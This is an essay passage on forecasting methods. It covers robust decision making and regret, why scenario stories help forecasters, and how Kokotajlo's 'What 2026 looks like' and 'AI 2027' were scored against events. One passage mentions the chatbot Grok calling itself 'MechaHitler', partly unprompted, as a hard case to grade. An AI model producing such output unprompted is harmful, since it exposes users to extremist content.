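Lempert and colleagues ask what people can do now that will work well in most futures, rather than what the future will bring. Their method, *robust decision making*, starts with possible plans, uncertain factors that the planners don't control, measures of success, and a computer model that connects them. The computer varies the uncertain factors to generate hundreds to millions of futures. People use the results to suggest a plan that seems to do well. The computer then searches for the futures in which that plan does worst, and people use those cases to improve it. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters, since analysts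 can examine a suspicious case later and remove it.

They compare plans by *regret*, which is how much worse a plan does in some future than the best available plan would have done there. If *P*(*j*, *f*) is the result of plan *j* in future *f*, then

regret(*j*, *f*) = max *P*(*k*, *f*) − *P*(*j*, *f*),

where the maximum is over all the available plans *k*. A robust plan has small regret across a wide range of futures.

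Suppose Anna can hold her party in the open garden or hire a marquee. In the garden, the party would be a 10 on a dry afternoon and a 0 on a wet one. In the marquee, which is expensive and a little stuffy, it would be a 6 in any weather.

| Plan | Result if dry | Result if wet | Regret if dry | Regret if wet | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open garden, tuned to the baseline | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
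| Marquee, robust | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The marquee has the smaller maximum regret. If Anna trusted a weather forecast, she could compare averages instead. If the probability of a dry afternoon is *p*, the garden averages 10*p*, so it beats the marquee when *p* is above 60 percent. She only needs to know whether *p* is above or below 60 percent. Lempert and colleagues recommend asking, whenever an analysis uses probabilities, how different they would have to be to change the conclusion.

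A plan's regret depends on which other plans are on the list, which can cause problems. Suppose a friend offers Anna balloon rides, which would make a dry party a 13 and a wet one a −5. She rejects them as too risky, but the offer raises the marquee's regret on a dry afternoon from 4 to 7, while the garden's largest regret stays at 6. If she picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, she should now switch from the marquee to the garden because of a plan she has already rejected. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that this rule has several such problems, and that it can give too much weight to very unlikely disasters. They use regret to guide a discussion about where a plan fails, and don't let the single worst case decide.

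The best plan is often one that can be changed later. Suppose Anna can pay a deposit worth 1 point and decide about the marquee on the morning of the party. If the morning forecast is reliable, she gets a 9 on a dry day and a 5 on a wet one. Her regret, measured against the best outcomes in the original table, would be 1 either way. This plan has the best average of the three whenever the chance of a dry day is between 25 and 83 percent.

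Lempert and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they applied their method to economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed plan was robust, so they turned to plans that respond to events, including one called Safety Valve, and then looked for the futures in which Safety Valve did worst. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy that makes sure emissions fall but has a mechanism to keep the cuts from becoming too expensive.

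Some people want to plan for AI in this way. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* suggests generating thousands of AI scenarios by computer and designing policies that do well in almost all of them, since preparing extensively for the one to three most likely is often futile. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and on keeping its options open, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues' Plan A is very different because it depends on governments working together to change the course of AI.

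Building the model is the difficult part. A computer can easily try a thousand values for the growth rate of computing power, but Lempert and colleagues admit that it is harder to automate changes in how the factors affect one another. World3 left out prices, and running it a million times would not have added them. Nobody has a model of a society of ems that connects wages, friendship and city planning, and it would be hard to start one without a description of that society.

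### Why a story can help a forecaster

Kokotajlo told Collier that he encourages everyone to do ordinary probability forecasting, and that a story is "a complement to it rather than a substitute." One reason to write a story as well is that writing it can expose holes in its plot.

Separate forecasts can hide such holes. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance that AIs will write nearly all software in 2035, and a 70 percent chance that companies will employ more programmers then than now. Each number may seem reasonable alone, but they add up to 140 percent, so there must be at least a 40 percent chance that both things happen. The forecaster should be able to describe that world. Perhaps cheap software creates so much demand that companies need more people to supervise the AIs. If no such story seems believable, at least one of the forecasts is too high.

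A careful forecaster could find this problem without a story by asking how likely each event is if the other happens. But twenty forecasts make 190 pairs, and few people will check them all. Someone writing a story has to fit all twenty together, although only in one combination.

Writing a scenario can also raise new questions. When Kokotajlo reached 2026 in his story, he began to wonder what chatbots would come to believe about themselves and their place in the world. He told Collier that he only thought to ask because he had written that far. The Centre for Future Generations used his story for early ideas about which factors to track in its own set of scenarios.

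Forecasting can also catch mistakes that are easy to miss in a story. Kokotajlo had imagined AI assistants playing video games with their users, which fitted his plot. He hadn't realised how expensive it would be for an AI to process the moving images, or how little extra revenue this feature would bring in, and he said afterwards that he should have done more "napkin math". He also overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, but he had given so few numbers that he couldn't say by how much.

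### Choosing a tool

An insurer setting a price needs a probability, and even a poor estimate will be more useful than an excellent narrative. A company that wants its managers to recognise an unwelcome change early may do better with four contrasting scenarios, though the evidence for this is thin. Morgan and Keith's lists suit an engineer who knows which quantity matters but not how large it will be. Robust decision making is better for a government that already has several policies to choose from, a usable model and advisers who will never agree on the probabilities.

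A single detailed baseline is most useful before any of these methods, when people don't yet know which quantities to estimate or which plans to compare. It also lets an author go into more depth. Hanson could spend pages on the cooling of em cities because he was describing only one future. An author who split the same amount of time among ten scenarios would have to leave out most of that detail, including many claims that an engineer or an economist could check.

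Morgan, in *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, recommends starting with the decision and asking whether a different prediction would change it. If not, there is no reason to predict. If it would, the next step is to ask whether anyone can predict precisely enough to help. If nobody can, Morgan recommends looking for a robust plan or one that people can carry out in stages. For example, someone deciding whether to buy shares in case ems arrive may not need to know whether the em economy would double every month or every year. If Hanson is right that humans will live on their investments, owning some would be a good idea in either case.

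## Scoring a detailed scenario

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote that nobody would train substantially bigger AI models in 2024 than in 2023. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) ranks this among his most impressive predictions. In 2026 Collier described it to him as a failed prediction, because companies had trained some bigger models, and he agreed. Each grader had to decide how much bigger a model must be to count as “substantially” bigger.

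### From a story to a score

A story gives no probabilities for most of its claims, so graders can't apply the logarithmic score. They start by splitting the text into claims, and how they split it affects the result. The 2025 evaluation found 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. One sentence about 2023 says that the biggest models have half a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year to train and use up much of Nvidia's chip output. If three of these were right and one wrong, a grader who treats the sentence as a single claim might mark it wrong, while one who splits it would record three hits and a miss. Graders can also easily overlook claims. The evaluator missed the forecast that the chatbot market would grow faster than 30 percent a year, though it contained the words "I predict".

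Graders then have to decide what would make each claim true. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The evaluator first compared this with a model that had taken 3.5 × 10²⁴, about 14 times less. At a commenter's suggestion, the evaluator then compared it with one that had taken 3 × 10²⁵. The prediction looks much better in the second comparison, but finding a run of about the right size doesn't show that nobody did a bigger one.

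Graders also need a rule for claims that get the date wrong. Kokotajlo's scenario describes China and the United States as being in a full chip battle in 2024, with export controls. Collier dates the start of the restrictions to 2022. The claim describes 2024 correctly but is two years late if read as a prediction of when the battle would begin, so a grader could reasonably give it full credit, half credit or none.

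Some claims also matter more than others, or are harder to get right. The evaluator used a scale from Arb, a research group that had graded the predictions of past futurists. Each claim gets 0, 1 or 2 for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 means people generally knew the claim already, and 5 means there was no trend to base it on. The claim's score is its correctness multiplied by its difficulty.

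Suppose the claim about bigger models has a difficulty of 4. If "substantially bigger" means ten times the computing power, the claim is probably right and scores 8. If any clear increase counts, the claim is wrong and scores 0. A grader who can't decide would give it 4. The average over all 35 claims was 3.37, and changing this one from 8 to 0 would lower the average only to 3.14. But if a strict grader changed ten such claims from 8 to 0, the average would fall to about 1.1.

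The last step is to choose a comparison, since an average of 3.37 means little by itself. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 2.50 in Arb's report. The evaluator called this comparison somewhat unfair, because Asimov predicted events 36 years away on average, while Kokotajlo predicted events only a few years away.

### The results for *What 2026 looks like*

| Year described | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share right | Share with half credit |
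|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% | 83% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% | 56% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% | 67% |

The counts for each year come from the 2025 evaluation, which misprints two of the totals as 8 and 6. Accuracy falls with time, as expected when each year builds on the last. Every claim the evaluator marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo made no clear mistakes on points where experts already agreed. His technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society.

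The evaluator spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Another reader might have scored some claims very differently. The evaluator thought Kokotajlo was furthest off when he wrote that excitement about AI would begin to fade in 2024, but a commenter called that claim "completely on the money".

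For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts. It got 48 percent fully right, or 57 percent with half credit for partly correct forecasts. Kokotajlo's figures are higher, and he was forecasting further ahead. But the report selects about ten falsifiable forecasts a year, and it would probably leave out a claim like "the hype is building", which counts as one of Kokotajlo's 35.

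Collier's interview also covers the later years, but without a numerical score. She credited Kokotajlo with predicting that revenue in 2023 would recover training costs within about a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at the end of that year, when training a leading model cost more than $100 million. If "recover" means after paying to run the models, revenue alone isn't enough to judge the prediction. Collier also gave him credit for predicting the chip controls, though he got the date wrong, and the arrival of useful AI agents.

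Kokotajlo was wrong about chip supply. In his story, new factories ease the shortage in 2024, but most of the factories were late and the shortage got worse. The internet also did not split into separate territories. He had imagined a Christian Coalition with its own email, social network and payment system. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed.

The claims about propaganda are harder to grade because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. Kokotajlo counted the claims as a miss, but told Collier that the effect of propaganda might be exactly as large as he had predicted or close to nothing.

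A grader could give Kokotajlo's prediction about the game Diplomacy almost any mark. An AI called Cicero played it about as well as people in 2022, three years earlier than in the story, but only when its opponents didn't know it was an AI. The prediction that AIs would play well by 2025 therefore looks mostly right, but the prediction that this would lead to useful assistants, which matters more to the plot, was wrong. Propaganda also takes up a large part of the story. A grader who weighted claims by their importance to the plot would probably give Kokotajlo a lower mark than one who cared mainly about what AI could do.

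### The pace of *AI 2027*

For *AI 2027*, Lifland and Kokotajlo measured how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. In the simplest case, if something happens *m* months after publication in the scenario and *n* months after in reality, the pace is *m*/*n*.

A short delay early in a scenario can imply a much longer one later if the pace stays the same. In autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year "substantially vindicated" and put progress about one month behind. The scenario was published in April, so events predicted to take four months had taken about five, which is 0.8 times the predicted pace. At that pace, an event predicted for 32 months after publication would come eight months late.

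In their first full grading, in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo settled on about 65 percent. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They averaged within each category first instead, because they considered computing power a less important sign of progress than what AIs can do. This lowered the score to between 58 and 66 percent.

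The individual results varied widely. The forecasters had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that they had averaged revenue and valuation into a single figure of 80 percent, which hides that revenue was ahead of schedule and valuation was behind. The time horizon was at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a real run of the forecasters' model, and 0.66 times when compared with the faulty curve they had originally published.

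The lowest score, 17 percent, was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. After *AI 2027* came out, METR found in a trial that programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project then decided that its uplift estimate for early 2025 had been too high. As an example with invented numbers, suppose it had expected uplift to rise from 1.10 to 1.30, and now thinks uplift rose from 1.00 to 1.13. The gain is 0.03 if measured from the original starting point, or 15 percent of the expected 0.20, but 0.13 if measured from the corrected one, or 65 percent. AI Futures Project acknowledged that its method was arguably too harsh here, since the low score came mostly from the mistaken starting point.

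Lifland and Kokotajlo also went through the scenario's text and found most of it on schedule. Some of it was easy to get right, because a long passage about how companies train AIs to follow a written specification was already true when they published it, as they admitted. They were more clearly wrong about the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and now put at zero to two months.

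One claim in the story was hard to grade despite a careful attempt to define it in advance. The story says that by late 2025 chatbots in ordinary use no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, and a footnote excludes cases where users prompt the bad behaviour. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". Users had prompted some of this and some of it was spontaneous, so the graders couldn't say whether it counted.

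*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the increase may come from a change of method, because the update also dropped the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmarks, where progress on SWE-bench had been slow. The update counts the chapter on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", as more of a miss, because the Chinese government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects. But the chapter's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones looked about right.

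### Late 2026

The results changed again in November, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 percent. AI's contribution to research, the worst result in the first grading, was now ahead of schedule.

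METR's estimate is uncertain, though. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the low end the five-month lead would shrink or disappear. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusion.

At the end of 2026, reality is ahead of *AI 2027* on one important measure but apparently behind it on the time horizon, the length of tasks AIs can complete. The original model behind the scenario, set to the scenario's speed, had AIs completing tasks of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, with an 80 percent success rate by then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were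 doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, getting from 27 hours to 120 would take nearly eight months, and the horizon at 80 percent is shorter than 27 hours. But the scenario describes the models companies use internally, which may be well ahead of the public ones.

The authors use the pace to revise their forecasts. Most of the scenario's dramatic events take place in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes a constant pace, and their own forecasts show how quickly the evidence can shift. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of a leading company's coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it had moved to November 2027. At the start of the year, a critic could have cited Kokotajlo's median as evidence that the scenario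 was far too fast.

All of the authors now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance somewhat below 50 percent. He worries that some people have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility.

### Kokotajlo's challenge

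Kokotajlo expected people to point out his mistakes in hindsight. In *What 2026 looks like*, he challenged anyone who used those mistakes as evidence against his judgment to produce their own story from 2021. If it was equally detailed and more accurate, he would "bow deeply in respect".

This is a reasonable reply to someone who claims to have known better all along. A person who published nothing in 2021 has no errors on record only because they left no predictions to check. Requiring a similar level of detail also stops a critic from scoring better by making only three safe predictions.

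But some critics thought that nobody could predict AI five years ahead well enough for others to rely on it. They never claimed that they could do better, and they had little reason to write a story. The challenge also excludes anyone who made accurate forecasts without putting them in a story. A grader could also compare the scenario with a mechanical forecast, by extending the trends of 2020 and 2021 to 2026 and counting how many of Kokotajlo's hits the result reproduces. His figures for the size of models came largely from trends like these, but the sequence from chatbots to agents would be much harder to get that way.

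Other forecasts from around the same time are better comparisons for *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast the year's developments. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, the respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81. *AI 2027* had also overestimated this score. The respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two, while the scenario's figure for the top company was only about 10 percent too low.

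*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a programmer who disliked *AI 2027*, comes closer to meeting the challenge. It lists what will and will not happen by the end of 2027. AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, will not substantially speed up software projects, and will still make mistakes that no five-year-old would make. The list isn't a story, but its predictions have a deadline and can be proved wrong. If METR is right about Anthropic, the claim about software projects already looks doubtful. One *AI 2027* author agreed with most of the list as a description of the median case, so even a good result for the critic would not show that the scenario's authors had been badly wrong about the probabilities.

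### The scenarios people remember

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's introduction to *AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on Kokotajlo's 2021 post could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history. People graded the post because its predictions had held up. If they hadn't, the post would probably have had few readers by 2025, and hardly anyone would have spent an hour scoring it.

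Luck is hard to rule out when people remember the accurate scenarios and forget the rest. Suppose each detailed scenario has a 2 percent chance of looking impressively accurate by accident. If a hundred people each write one, the chance that at least one looks impressive is 87 percent. If only ten people do, the chance is 18 percent. Few people were writing dated, detailed stories about AI in 2021, which makes pure luck a weaker explanation, but nobody has a full list of those stories. A fair test would grade every story from the workshop for which Kokotajlo wrote his, including the forgotten ones.

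Some forecasts were less successful. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025*, another forecaster who had made year-by-year predictions gave "probably D" to the claim that readers of the forum LessWrong would upvote an AI-written post in 2022, and a D-minus to the claim that AI would regularly fool people in ten-minute conversations that year. *2025 in AI predictions* collects many people's forecasts, whether or not they came true. The failures include a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2025, and an offer to bet up to $100,000 on human-level theorem proving by the end of that year. Collections like this help, although someone still has to choose what goes into them.

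*AI 2027* partly avoids this problem. Its readers chose it before anyone knew how it would turn out, and its authors have published both good and bad results since. But many of those readers paid attention because of Kokotajlo's earlier success. When Collier asked him how much that success should count in favour of the new scenario, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He pointed out that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological change. The earlier scenario went from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. *AI 2027* has many more steps, most of them unprecedented.

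Graders can reduce the problem of hindsight by stating early what evidence would change their verdicts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for each verdict in its assessment of a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade. The essay therefore scores three out of four if the unresolved predictions are excluded, and three out of eight if they are included.

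### When the premise never comes true

All of these methods depend on observable events. If nobody ever makes cheap ems, a grader could mark every prediction in *The Age of Em* wrong because the em cities it describes don't exist. The grader could also mark every prediction right, by the convention in elementary logic that "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. Either way, the claim that em wages would fall close to the cost of running an em would get the same mark as the claim that they would stay far above it.

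In June 2016 Hanson proposed a substitute, asking critics to accept his main premises and judge how well each forecast agreed with what widely accepted theory would imply. He asked them to set aside how likely they found the scenario and whether they believed the forecast.

Hanson also wanted an overall mark, because readers can't tell from a critic's rejection of a few forecasts what the critic thinks of the rest. He asked critics to imagine giving the same task to a large random sample of tenured social science professors. Each professor would make as many forecasts as possible wherever standard theory offered a much better than random chance of being right. He asked the critics to then estimate his percentile among these professors, once for average accuracy and once for the number of forecasts.

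The second ranking keeps forecasters from winning by making only a few forecasts. A professor who gets nine of ten forecasts right is 90 percent accurate. Someone who gets 200 of 300 right is only 67 percent accurate, but has told readers far more about the scenario.

Bryan Caplan put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy, which means that about four professors in five would have done better. He gave no figure for the number of forecasts. He based his answer on his complaint that no standard theory says whom employers would copy. (This was before he checked five random pages of the book and softened his view.)

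Caplan's answer doesn't quite fit Hanson's question, because the professors would have no such theory either. Most of them could do better than Hanson only if they happened to share Caplan's view about docile ems, or if they made better use of existing theories. Caplan was mostly judging whether the forecasts were true, which Hanson had called a different standard. But he also found a weakness in Hanson's own standard, because it gives no guidance on questions that existing theories don't cover, and some of those gaps may affect a large part of the book.

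Even a high percentile would leave a lot untested. Economists and sociologists developed their theories by studying humans, who can't copy themselves or run at a thousand times normal speed, so a forecast could follow perfectly from a theory that fails for ems and still get full marks. An original forecast that turned out to be right could lose marks for departing from the consensus. Checking forecasts one at a time also doesn't show whether they could all be true in the same world, and the ranking doesn't test whether ems will ever exist.

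Nobody has run the comparison, so the 20th percentile is one critic's guess. Someone could run a small version by giving Hanson's premises to twenty professors who haven't read the book, mixing their forecasts with his, and asking specialists to grade them without knowing who wrote which. Researchers can also test some of the borrowed theories without waiting for ems. For example, Hanson expects poverty to bring back conservative values, and they could check whether that has happened in countries that became much poorer.
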